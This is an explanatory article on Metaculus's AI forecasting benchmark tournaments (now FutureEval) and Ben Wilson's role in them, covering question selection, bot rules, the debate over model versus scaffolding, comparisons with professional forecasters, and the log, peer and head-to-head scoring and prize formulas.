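# Ben Wilson and Metaculus's AI Benchmarking tournament: how forecasting bots are tested and scored against human professionals

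## The tournament series and Ben Wilson's part in it

Metaculus is a website where people assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of real events. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that users have made more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions in twelve years. Since July 2024, Metaculus has also run prize tournaments for computer programs that forecast future events. In most seasons, ten paid human forecasters have worked on some of the same questions, which shows how far the programs are from the best people. Ben Wilson, a research engineer at Metaculus, now runs the project, which has been called FutureEval since 2026.

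A forecasting question names an event or quantity, sets a date and gives written criteria for deciding the outcome. One example in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* is whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. After the date passes, Metaculus resolves the question by checking events against the criteria and recording the answer (here, Yes). Nobody can score a forecast until the question resolves. A forecaster who had said 80% did better on this question than one who had said 40%. If the criteria don't clearly settle the outcome, Metaculus annuls the question and does not score forecasts on it.

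A bot is a program that researches a question and submits a forecast without human involvement, usually using one or more large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Bots are compared with two human benchmarks, the Community Prediction and the Pros. The Community Prediction is the median of all forecasts on a Metaculus question, with more weight given to recent ones. It is hard to beat; according to Metaculus, it has placed in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. The Pros are even harder to beat. Metaculus selects them for their strong track records and clear explanations of their reasoning, and pays them to forecast.

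### Why the questions are about the future

A quicker way to test a forecasting bot is to give it old questions with known answers and ask it to forecast as if the events had not happened yet. In such a backtest, however, the answers can leak. A model's training text may include news of the outcome, and telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work well. In a 2026 synthesis for Metaculus, Wilson cites a paper that found a 52% gap in forecast error when researchers asked models to pretend not to know. The bot's web search can also leak the answer, since a search engine may return an article written or edited after the event.

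A 2024 dispute illustrates how much the details of a test can affect its result. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, announced a "superhuman AI forecasting bot" based on a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. Forecasts were measured by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The bot scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. But the bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The bot beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a statistical correction that shifts probabilities along a fitted curve, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Wilson adds in his synthesis that an informal test on other questions failed to reproduce the result, and that wrongly dated Google results may have let later news into the bot's research.

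That claim came about two months after the first tournament opened, so it cannot have prompted the series, but it did shape how Metaculus explained it. In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, a method post written during the first season, Metaculus sided with the political forecaster Nate Silver, who doubted that AI would soon replace human forecasters. The post contrasted live questions with backtests. A live question has no answer yet, so none can leak through the training data or any other source. Because each season uses new questions, nobody can tune a bot to a fixed test.

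When Metaculus announced the tournament in 2024, it wrote that AI forecasting was well below human level but that the gap was narrowing, and it wanted to know how fast. It also argued that forecasting draws on several abilities at once, so a good score would be hard to achieve through narrow training. On the current project page, Metaculus adds that the test need never become too easy, because question writers can always ask about something more obscure or further in the future.

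A live season takes months to produce scores on a few hundred questions, about a hundred of which the Pros also forecast, while a backtest can immediately score a bot on as many old questions as one likes. Bots could also still copy other people's forecasts on live questions, so Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from them.

### From AI Benchmarking to FutureEval

The first of four planned quarterly seasons opened on 8 July 2024, with the last due to end in the middle of 2025. Metaculus reported in July 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated model credits for the entrants. The early seasons used only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wilson and Bash.

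After the four quarters, Metaculus moved to seasons of about four months, starting with Fall 2025 and followed by Spring 2026 and Summer 2026. The list of posts on its news page shows a plan for "another year" on 22 July 2025. In December 2025 Wilson announced the next season as the "Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark", and bots began forecasting on 7 January. On 12 February Metaculus introduced FutureEval as the new home for all its AI forecasting work, and the tournament had taken the FutureEval name by the time the season closed in April.

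The Spring 2026 report calls its season the fifth, although it was the sixth counting every season from July 2024. "Fifth" probably counts only the seasons with a Pro comparison, of which there were four before Spring 2026. The report treats Fall 2025 as the previous tournament when it ranks bots, but uses the second quarter of 2025 when it compares bots with Pros.

FutureEval now also includes a model leaderboard and MiniBench, which run alongside the main tournament. For the leaderboard, which dates from February 2026, Metaculus gives the major AI models the same simple prompt on most of its open questions and updates the ranking as questions resolve. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the zero point of the scale. The ranking counts only the forecasts a model makes in its first year on the site, since a model's forecasts tend to get worse as its training data ages. In MiniBench, a two-week tournament on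 automatically generated questions, developers can try out a change and see scores soon afterwards. In Metaculus's survey, 54% of participants said they found it useful for that.

### Wilson's role, and who wrote what

People other than Ben Wilson started the series and wrote up its first two seasons. Tom Liptay wrote up the results for the third quarter of 2024, which were published that October. Liptay and Molly Hickman, whom FAS's *Molly Hickman* describes as a technical product manager at Metaculus, wrote *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* (2025). Wilson and his colleague John Bash wrote the next two reports. The one on the first quarter of 2025 was published that June, and the one on the second quarter in October.

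The authorship of two other documents is less clear. The 2024 method post thanks Hickman, Metaculus's chief executive Deger Turan and several others for reading drafts, which suggests that someone else was the main author. The Spring 2026 report gives Wilson's address for questions about the analysis, which is weaker evidence of authorship than a signature.

Foresight Institute's page *Benjamin Wilson* describes him as an AI research engineer who is "currently running FutureEval", and his forum profile lists him as a research engineer at Metaculus. Neither page gives his start date, but the earliest post under his name on the FutureEval news page, about automated prompt writing, is dated 9 June 2025, so he had joined by then.

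He was building tools for the tournament well before that. pepy.tech's *forecasting-tools* lists Wilson as the author of a free software package of the same name. PyPI (2024), the public index of Python packages, has a version from October 2024 that could already enter the Metaculus competition. The package's demonstration site used the name "mokoresearch" and didn't mention Metaculus in its address. This would fit a private project that Wilson later brought to his employer, but it doesn't prove that the package began that way.

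Wilson's package is separate from the template bot, a ready-made bot that newcomers can copy. Metaculus published a template with the launch in July 2024, a notebook that fetched news from the search service Perplexity and put a single prompt to GPT-4o. Wilson's package came later, and its December 2024 documentation on PyPI (2024) says its TemplateBot "models the Metaculus templates". Wilson added a framework for building better bots. By spring 2025, as PyPI shows, a developer could write one new research step and up to three new forecasting steps, one for each type of question, and leave the package to fetch questions, read the model's answers, combine several forecasts and submit the result. Newcomers who wanted a working bot in half an hour could start from a template that Metaculus hosted.

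By November 2026 the package had about 1.46 million downloads. That figure includes automated installs, so it doesn't show how many people used the package. Entrants who followed the December 2024 instructions scheduled their bots to run every 15 minutes, so one user could account for many downloads.

### Does the model matter more, or what surrounds it?

Most of Wilson's public argument about the results concerns whether a bot's accuracy comes mainly from its language model or from its scaffolding. Scaffolding is the code around the model that runs searches, splits up the problem, queries several models and combines their answers.

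Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, concluded that the model matters more than the scaffolding. Their evidence was the performance of the Metac Bots, which Metaculus runs itself and which cannot win prizes. A typical one does a single news search and gives the model a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question might resolve No or Yes, and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combination of the answers. Despite having very little scaffolding, such bots did extremely well when they had the newest model.

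| Season | Best plain Metac Bot | Bots in the season | Position as share of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th | 55 | top 7% |
| Q4 2024 | 6th | 44 | top 14% |
| Q1 2025 | 1st | 45 | top 2% |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd | 96 | top 2% |
| Fall 2025 | 14th | 134 | top 10% |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | 173 | top 10% |

The model behind the best bot changed from GPT-4o to OpenAI's successive reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. The bot that stayed on GPT-4o fell from 4th place to 17th, then 44th, then 82nd. Its prompt hardly changed, so it is a rough control, though Wilson and Bash point out that ranks also depend on how many new bots join.

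I would also qualify the second-place finish in 2025. According to the report, most entrants avoided o3 because of its cost.

Metaculus ran it anyway, so its simple bot competed against bots with weaker models. That supports the claim that the model matters, but is less useful for judging what good scaffolding could do with an equally strong model.

Metaculus's 2026 *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covers 39 developers from the Fall 2025 season, concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. By then, 34 of the 39 did. The change from earlier findings is smaller than it seems, because when nearly all entrants have a model of the same quality, the model can no longer explain why some of them win.

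Wilson's synthesis estimates that scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress. In Fall 2025 the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question (a peer score measures how much more accurate a forecaster was than the others on the same question). New frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. This comparison is fairer than the ranks in the table because it holds the model fixed. But these were the five highest-scoring bots, so some of their lead is probably luck, which would make the estimate too high. The size of the effect matters when reading Metaculus's graph of AI progress over time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the graph covers only out-of-the-box models such as GPT and Claude,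 without forecasting scaffolds.

Spring 2026 was the first season in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten, and Metaculus reads this as a sign that scaffolding keeps improving. The ranks alone are weak evidence for that, because 18th of 173 is no worse than 6th of 44 as a share of the field. The bots also used different models. The best Metac Bot used GPT-5.1 all season, while entrants could switch to newer models as they came out, and nine of the ten best-placed survey respondents had used GPT-5.4. Use of GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with score of any feature in the spring survey (0.42), although no feature remained statistically significant after correction for the 33 tests.

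Wilson still holds much the same view on prompts, that a better one cannot lift a weaker model to the frontier. In one experiment, a GPT-4.1 bot entered the Fall 2025 season with an optimised prompt that had done well when judged against the Community Prediction. It averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the ordinary prompt. But the following spring, the same optimised bot came seventh among the 65 Metac Bots, slightly ahead of a bot with the much newer GPT-5.2. The margins of error are wide enough for that to be chance.

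Wilson is more sceptical about claims that bots have caught up with the best humans. In May 2026 he wrote that such claims rested mostly on backtests, and that no large live test had reliably reproduced them. He thought best of AIA Forecaster, whose developers reported a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for top human forecasters on past questions. Their live test had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices, so it did not settle whether the system matched top forecasters. Wilson wrote this before the Spring 2026 comparison, in which the Pros' lead shrank enough that chance could explain it.

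In the Summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, a bot from the British startup Mantic finished eighth of about 550 entrants, the first bot to reach the top ten there. Wilson applied the same caution to this live result, warning in September 2025 against reading much into it because the contest had only about 60 questions. Many entrants also forecast just a handful of questions, and the scoring rewards frequent updates, which a program can make with little effort. A Metac Bot in the same contest came 37th of 551 overall, in the top 7%, but also 37th of the 51 entrants who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, so its relative standing depended heavily on which rivals were counted.

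## How questions are chosen and how bots and Pros answer them

Each season needs several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* lists the sources for the first season, in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus copied every question from the Quarterly Cup, its regular contest for human forecasters. It added other new questions from the main site, altered some existing ones to resolve by the end of the quarter, and wrote more just for the bots. It also used easily checked figures, such as the economic statistics in FRED, a US Federal Reserve database.

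For Spring 2026, Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced that most questions would come from the site's regular feed, to allow a comparison with the Community Prediction. The plan for Summer 2026 was to mix custom questions with questions from the main site. Metaculus' own question writers largely avoid the entertainment questions that fill prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability.

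Bots that share questions with human forecasters could copy their forecasts. The rules allow this, since a bot may use anything that human forecasters can generally get, including public forecasts on Metaculus or elsewhere. Metaculus therefore has to prevent copying through timing and its choice of questions. The Quarterly Cup for the last quarter of 2024 had 49 questions, and Metaculus told the human entrants in *Q4 2024 Quarterly Cup* (2024) that bots would be forecasting on copies. The following quarter, Metaculus gave the bots 27 of the Cup's 42 questions. In both quarters, the bots' copies closed before the site revealed the Community Prediction.

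Metaculus also tries to avoid questions with a close match on its own site, on other prediction sites or in financial markets. If a market already had a price for the same event, a bot could submit that price and do well without doing its own reasoning. Bots can still look for forecasts on similar questions, and seven of the 19 developers who answered a survey after the second quarter of 2025 had bots that did. TomL2bot, one of the season's better bots, tried this with Metaculus questions, but its developer found that it didn't help.

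Most of the binary (yes-or-no) questions also resolve No. The share was 80% in the second quarter of 2025 and 67% in Spring 2026, compared with about 70% on the main site. Developers can build this tendency into a bot. The prompt for pgodzinai, the top bot in the last quarter of 2024, stated that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes.

### From yes-or-no questions to full distributions

Every question in the two 2024 seasons was binary, because the Metaculus software for entering numeric forecasts was complicated and Metaculus wanted to test the bots' reasoning rather than their ability to use the software. For example, it asked whether US GDP would be above 2%, and separately whether it would be above 4%, instead of asking for the figure itself.

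This workaround happened to reveal how inconsistent the bots' forecasts were. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* gives the example of three questions about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September 2024: whether it would exceed $1.5 trillion, whether it would exceed $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. The probabilities for the last two have to add up to the probability for the first. On average, the Pros' median forecasts came to 1.02 times the correct sum, and the top bots' came to 1.24 times. When Metaculus split a multiple-choice question into separate binary ones, the bots' probabilities often added up to more than 150%. Phil Godzin, the software engineer behind pgodzinai, suspects that much of his bot's success came from having a model group related questions and forecast them together.

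In the first quarter of 2025 Metaculus began asking numeric and multiple-choice questions directly. The three types call for different answers:

- For a binary question, the bot submits one probability. An example from 2024 is whether Nvidia would have the largest market value in the world at the end of the year (it did not).
- For a multiple-choice question, the bot submits a probability for each option. One in Spring 2026 concerned where the US agency NOAA would rank March 2026 among the warmest Marches on record. The options were first, second or third, fourth to tenth, and outside the top ten. The answer was second or third.
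- For a numeric question, the bot submits a probability distribution over a range of values. One was the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

Asking directly forces the probabilities to add up, so Godzin expected to lose some of his advantage. The change also changed the rankings. A Metac Bot using OpenAI's o1 won the first season with the new question types, but Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) notes that four other bots beat it on the binary questions alone.

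Some of the difficulty with the new question types was in the programming, where errors lower a bot's measured accuracy even when the forecast behind them is sound. One developer in the next season reported that about 30% of individual runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, often because the model had listed its percentiles out of order. Another said their bot's biggest loss came from getting the units wrong on a question measured in millions.

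Each numeric question has a lower and an upper bound, and the API (the interface through which programs exchange data with the site) rejects any forecast that puts almost no probability between them. Without this check, a single forecast could receive an extremely bad score. Metaculus points out that its website doesn't let people enter such forecasts either, but concedes that bots avoid the penalty for their worst ones. In mid-2025 it could also point out that bots still did much worse than Pros on numeric questions. It could no longer say this by Spring 2026, when numeric questions were the only type on which the top bots did slightly better than Pros. But the rejected forecasts came especially from weaker models, so they probably had little effect on the ten best bots.

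The other problem was that some developers found a way to gain points without forecasting any better. Suppose the answer to a question must be a whole number from 0 to 20, and the site divides that range into 200 bins. A smooth forecast spreads each whole number's probability over about ten bins, only one of which can contain the answer. A bot that puts all of each number's probability in the bin containing that number gives the outcome about ten times as much probability. Metaculus calls the row of spikes a "porcupine distribution". People using the website can't easily do the same, because they have to shape their forecasts by clicking on a screen.

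When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to a discrete question, with one bin for each possible outcome. It did this for a question about monthly aircraft deliveries by Airbus, whose 152 possible outcomes were each number from 0 to 150 and anything higher. For Spring 2026, it also announced a cut in the maximum probability a bot could put in a single bin, from 0.59 to 0.2, the limit that already applied to people using the website.

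### Formats by season

The time allowed for a forecast changed even more than the question types.

| Season | Questions | Also put to Pros | Binary / numeric / multiple-choice | Open to bots | Time for Pros | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | over 300 | 113 | all binary | 24 hours | 1–3 days | 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 402 | 122 | all binary | – | – | 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 424 | 100 | 57% / 21% / 22% | 1 hour | 2 days | 45 |
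| Q2 2025 | 348 | 96 | 58% / 21% / 21% | 2 hours | 2 days | 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 300–500 planned | – | – | – | – | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 327 | 100 | 56% / 31% / 13% | 1.5 hours | 3 days | 173 |

Dashes mark missing figures. The counts for Q2 2025 leave out annulled questions, while those for Q1 2025 and Spring 2026 include them. The Spring 2026 total is 173 bots, but Metaculus's separate counts of 111 outside bots and 65 Metac Bots add up to 176.

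In the first season, five to ten questions opened every day at 10:30 a.m. US Eastern time and stayed open for 24 hours, so a developer could start the bot by hand once a day without missing any. In the first quarter of 2025, ten questions opened together at a random hour each weekday and closed at the end of that hour. Before that season began, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark* offered short practice questions every hour so developers could prepare for the new timetable. In the second quarter of 2025 and again in Spring 2026, questions opened one at a time, every two hours, day and night. Few people could keep up with that schedule manually for months, which discourages developers from helping their bots.

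### How a bot enters and what it may do

A developer signs up on the site, creates a bot account from the settings page and copies its access token, which works like a password for the program. The developer then adds the token to the bot's code, usually along with keys for a language model and a search service. Newcomers can try a template on a practice page with one question of every type. Developers can join at any point in the season.

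From then on the bot runs by itself. It uses the tournament's ID number to request the open questions through the API, and receives each question's text, background and resolution criteria. It searches for news, gives the material to one or more models, extracts a forecast from their output and submits it. It also has to post a comment explaining its reasoning. In the first season, a forecast without a comment did not count. Metaculus kept the comments private until the question closed and then published them, but did not score them. Only the forecast standing at the close counts, so one forecast per question is enough.

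In the second quarter of 2025, many entrants and the Metac Bots were using the same faulty template code to read multiple-choice answers. Metaculus relaunched the eight affected questions, which gave the bots a second chance, though not necessarily under the same conditions. Metaculus had noted in 2024 that earlier forecasts are usually visible when a question is repeated, which makes copying possible.

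The main rule for bots is "no human in the loop". Developers may not enter forecasts by hand or let their own opinion on a particular question influence the bot. They also may not adjust the bot after seeing what it would forecast on an open or upcoming question. They can still improve the bot during the season and test changes on questions that have already closed.

Metaculus would struggle to detect a private preview of this kind, so the rule depends partly on trust. As a check, prize winners have to provide either their code or a description of how the bot works. Metaculus accepts descriptions so as not to put off developers with proprietary methods. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also required developers to let a member of Metaculus inspect their code. Each user may enter one bot that is eligible for prizes, and since Fall 2025 developers have also had to complete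 a survey about their bots to remain eligible. Under the general competition rules of Metaculus (2025), bots cannot win prizes unless a contest specifically allows it.

### Simple and elaborate bots

A working bot can be as simple as the Metac Bots, which search the news once and run one prompt five times. Each is named after its model and search provider, so metac-gpt-4o+asknews uses GPT-4o and the news service AskNews. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster being interviewed for a job, then supplies the question, the background, the resolution criteria, a summary of the news and today's date, which the model couldn't otherwise determine. The model ends its answer with a probability, which the program extracts. Repeating the prompt helps because a model can give quite different answers each time. One developer found single runs too volatile even with a strong model.

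Metaculus leaves these bots unchanged all season. It ran three in the first season, 42 by the second quarter of 2025 and 65 in Spring 2026. They are imperfect controls. In the second quarter of 2025, their prompt left out the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions, an error Metaculus later corrected, and two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini were mistakenly submitting through the same account. Bots also miss questions when a provider is down or a model's answer is badly formatted. In Spring 2026, the average Metac Bot forecast on 307 of the 327 questions.

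One search can also miss a crucial fact. In 2024 Metaculus's GPT-4o bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would cease to be the Democratic candidate for vice president by 1 October. The news it had retrieved did not make clear that he was already the candidate, so it misread the question.

Much of the extra work done by the more elaborate bots is research. Panshul42, which won in the second quarter of 2025, produced one report on how often similar things had happened and another on the details of the case. It eventually did this in six or seven steps, running Google searches and reading the web pages it found, and then made five forecasts with three different models. GreeneiBot2, the Spring 2026 winner, ran several kinds of research in parallel. According to its developer, it also took screenshots of the pages linked in the resolution criteria and gave them to a model to read. This is useful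 when the answer depends on a figure on a particular web page that a news search might not find. In 2024, pgodzinai put more emphasis on combining answers. It ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme results and averaged the other six.

### How the Pros work

Metaculus pays the ten Pros so that the questions get enough human attention, aiming at "producing the best possible human benchmark". The Pros forecast in a private tournament, where they can read each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments.

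The Pros have days to forecast and can confer, while each bot works alone and has a couple of hours at most. Metaculus does not try to give both sides the same conditions because it wants the strongest human performance it can get. The difference in time may matter less than it appears. In Spring 2026 the bots' 90 minutes came at the end of the Pros' three days, so both sides could take account of late news. A Pro who forecast on the first day and never updated the forecast would have used older information than the bots.

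The Pros' ability to confer is probably their larger advantage. Metaculus suggested in 2025 that the Pros might be improving, partly because of practice as a team and better AI tools. The Pros it asked said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns had helped more than the tools. No bot in the comparison can confer with others in this way, because Metaculus combines the top bots' forecasts only after the bots have submitted them. The Pros may also use AI in their research, so the bots are not being compared with unaided humans.

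Conferring can also spread a mistake. One question in 2024 was whether China's youth unemployment rate for August would be above 18%. The Pros put the chance at 6% and the bots at 62%, and the answer was Yes. According to Metaculus, the Pros had relied on the usual seasonal decline. One of them wrote, "I agree with other forecasters that the median outcome is a decrease." The case shows how ten people can end up with far fewer than ten independent opinions, though a single case cannot show that discussion made the forecast worse.

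Metaculus has also changed how it chooses the Pros' questions. In the last quarter of 2024, it gave them questions that were somewhat harder and more uncertain than the rest. Such questions separate good forecasters from bad ones better than questions that everyone puts at 99%, but choosing them meant that the Pros' 122 questions were not a representative sample of the season's 402. In the first quarter of 2025, it picked the questions by hand to cover different themes and avoid outcomes that depended on each other. Since the second quarter of 2025, it has drawn them at random from each week's bot questions, with some limits to spread out the Pros' work.

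Although the Pros' questions were selected at random, they had far fewer problems than the others in Spring 2026. Metaculus dropped one of the 100 questions it gave to the Pros, but 29 of the 227 (13%) that only bots answered. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. It may be because the Pros see questions days before the bots do and can point out unclear wording in time for it to be fixed.

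## How forecasts become scores and prize money

When a question resolves, Metaculus looks up the probability each bot gave to the actual outcome. It uses those probabilities to calculate the scores, ranking and prize money.

### The log score

Metaculus starts from the log score, ln(p), which is the natural logarithm of the probability a bot gave to the outcome that occurred. A bot that gave that outcome 80% scores −0.22, and one that gave it 5% scores −3.00. A probability of 100% would score 0 and a probability of 0% would score minus infinity, but Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

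Awarding 0.8 points for saying 80% would be simpler, but forecasters could then gain by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die landing on six, which has a probability of about 17%. Under the simple rule, a forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score, saying 17% averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe.

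The same holds for any probability. Someone who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects to score p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). This expected score is highest when q equals p, the only point where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero.

The log score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A forecaster who raises a prediction from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

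Numeric questions need a different version of the score, because a forecast spread over a continuous range gives any exact value a probability of zero. Metaculus takes the logarithm of the forecast's density at the outcome, which measures how concentrated the bot's probability was there. It also adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, so a bot that put no probability near the outcome loses many points but not an unlimited number. If the outcome falls above or below the question's range, Metaculus scores the total probability the bot put on that side of the range, as it would on a yes-or-no question.

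### Peer scores

Log scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so Metaculus ranks bots by comparing them with each other. A bot's peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between its log score and those of the others:

peer score = 100 × average of [ln(own probability) − ln(other bot's probability)], taken over all the other bots

Suppose three bots forecast 80%, 60% and 30% on a question that resolves Yes. The first bot scores 28.8 points more than the second and 98.1 more than the third, so its peer score is the average of those two margins, 63.4.

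| Forecast | Log score if Yes | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.223 | +63.4 | −97.3 |
| 60% | −0.511 | +20.3 | +6.7 |
| 30% | −1.204 | −83.7 | +90.6 |

Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, because each bot is scored relative to the others. If every bot forecasts 99.9% and is right, they all get zero, so a question that easy doesn't change the standings. Metaculus took this into account in the last quarter of 2024 by asking more uncertain questions than before.

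Peer scores on numeric questions seem to be halved. The FAQ allows probability densities from 0.01 to about 35, which without halving could put two forecasts 816 points apart, but it lists the best possible numeric peer score as 408. Even with halving, a "porcupine" forecast with ten times its rivals' density at the outcome would gain about 115 points on them.

On the main site, Metaculus averages peer scores over the life of a question, with a score of zero for the time before someone's first forecast. This rewards people for forecasting early and updating often. In the bot tournament, where a question may be open for only 90 minutes, the same method would mostly reward fast programs. A bot that took an hour to submit would get a third of the score it would have earned by submitting at the start. Metaculus therefore uses spot peer scores, which count only the forecast in place when the question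 closes. This also lets Metaculus compare bots' and Pros' forecasts from the same moment.

### Head-to-head scores

Metaculus compares bots with Pros by calculating a spot peer score as if there were only two participants. If a question resolves Yes, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot's probability / Pros' probability). If it resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to No.

Two questions from the last quarter of 2024 show the size of these scores. One was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would stay at or above the highest in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot pgodzinai said 12%, the Pros' median was 86%, and the answer was Yes. The bot scored 100 × ln(0.12 / 0.86), or −196.9. The other was whether at least two million people in Alabama would be living in drought at the end of the year. The bot said 37%, the Pros said 91%, and the answer was No, so the bot scored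 100 × ln(0.63 / 0.09), or +194.6. If the answer had been Yes, it would have scored −90.0. Its possible loss was smaller than its possible gain because the Pros were more confident than the bot.

A high score on one question can also come from a mistake. On that season's question about Nvidia's market value, Metaculus found that the Pros knew the company was worth $3.6 trillion and forecast 72%, while the bot pgodzinai used a figure of $1.2 trillion and forecast 3%. The answer was No, and pgodzinai gained 124.3 points.

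Averages over a season are much smaller. The top bots averaged −11.3 against the Pros in the third quarter of 2024, which means they gave the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the Pros did, taking the geometric mean. Metaculus explains the score with imaginary questions whose true probability is always 50%. A forecaster who says either 28% or 72% at random will average about −11.3 against a perfect forecaster, who says 50% every time. (The exact lower figure is nearer 27.5%.) If the true probability is 10%, saying either 1.4% or 30% at random gives about the same average score.

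A head-to-head score uses only questions that both sides answered, so a bot that joins late is not at a disadvantage. But a bot can rank very differently on this score than in the tournament. In September 2024, mf-bot-3, the Metac Bot running Claude, was 40th among the bots but had the best head-to-head average against the Pros. Metaculus attributes part of the gap to one question about whether the song "Rockstar" would win a music award. mf-bot-3 gave it a 1% chance, while the median bot gave it 62%, and mf-bot-3 lost 383 points when the question resolved Yes. The Pros had not forecast that question, so it did not count in the head-to-head score.

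### Question weights

Metaculus often asks several questions about the same thing, such as whether a figure will be above 0, above 1 or above 2. A bot that misjudges the figure may lose points on all of them for a single mistake. Since the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus has planned to give linked questions lower weights when they open, so that the weights also affect the prizes.

The 2024 method post gives each question in a group of N logically linked questions a weight of log2(N + 1) / (N + 1). In a group of three, each question has a weight of log2(4) / 4, or 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of six counts as about 2.4 questions, and a group of 64 as about six. When Metaculus repeats a question, the second version has a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, partly because bots can often copy the earlier forecasts.

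The formula is a compromise, because three questions could contain anywhere from one question's worth of information, if they always had the same answer, to almost three, if their answers were nearly independent. Metaculus uses its own judgement for questions that are similar but not logically linked. For example, it gave lower weights to questions about Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's favourability ratings on two dates.

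Question weights made a large difference on the interim leaderboard of 22 September 2024. mf-bot-1, the GPT-4o bot later renamed metac-gpt-4o, had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms. Counting the three as 1.5 questions reduced the effect of these losses, and with weights applied to all the questions, the bot rose from 13th to 6th. RyansAGI, written by a Metaculus employee, fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these swings as a sign that the rankings were noisy. In Spring 2026, by contrast, removing the weights from the bot-only questions left the same ten bots at the top, and only those in 8th and 10th swapped places.

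### Rank and prizes

A bot's rank depends on the sum of its spot peer scores, each multiplied by the question's weight. A question it didn't forecast counts as zero. If Metaculus corrects an answer after announcing the winners, it normally doesn't change the prizes.

Standings during the season can be misleading, because a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve early only if the event happens. Early results therefore favour bots that give high probabilities. Metaculus excluded such questions from its interim analysis in 2024 but kept them in the public leaderboard.

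Metaculus divides the prize pool among eligible bots in proportion to the square of each bot's total score. A bot with a negative total gets nothing. Suppose three bots share $50,000 and have totals of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000. The squares are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1, so the bots receive about $32,100, $14,300 and $3,600.

The real prizes for the last quarter of 2024 were less lopsided because more bots shared the money. According to Metaculus, the winner had 4,020 points and earned $9,658 of the $30,000, while the runner-up had 2,737 points and earned $4,477. If Metaculus had split the pool in direct proportion to points, the winner would have received about $5,500. The sixth-place bot earned nothing because it was a Metac Bot.

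Metaculus had adopted this formula for all its tournaments in March 2024, before the bot series began. It wanted most of the money to go to the best forecasters, but not all of it to the winner. *New Tournament Scoring*, which Sylvain wrote for Metaculus, explains how Metaculus tested the options on past tournaments. Squared peer scores would have given the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%.

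The main alternatives replaced the square with an exponential, or replaced peer scores with baseline scores, which compare a forecast with an even spread of probability. With enough questions, a plain exponential gives the whole pool to one person. An adjusted version divided the money well but gave a good forecaster who joined halfway only 3% of the prize for a full season. The problem with baseline scores is that easy questions raise everyone's total. In one of Sylvain's examples, adding five questions that everybody gets right doubles a forecaster's squared baseline total but leaves the squared peer total unchanged.

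Each of the first four seasons had a $30,000 prize pool, and the pool has been $50,000 since Fall 2025. With the $1,000 MiniBench rounds every two weeks, Metaculus offers about $175,000 a year. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* showed a pool of $58,000 for Spring 2026, probably the $50,000 main pool plus eight MiniBench rounds. Metaculus doesn't pay prizes below a minimum and gives that money to higher-ranked bots. The minimum was $10 until June 2025 and is now $50.

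Developers can also get free model credits. For Summer 2026, Metaculus (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as donors and AskNews as a search partner. These credits can be worth more than a small prize. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) reports that the top 15 prize winners in Fall 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, which would come to $420 over 300 questions.

### What the rules reward

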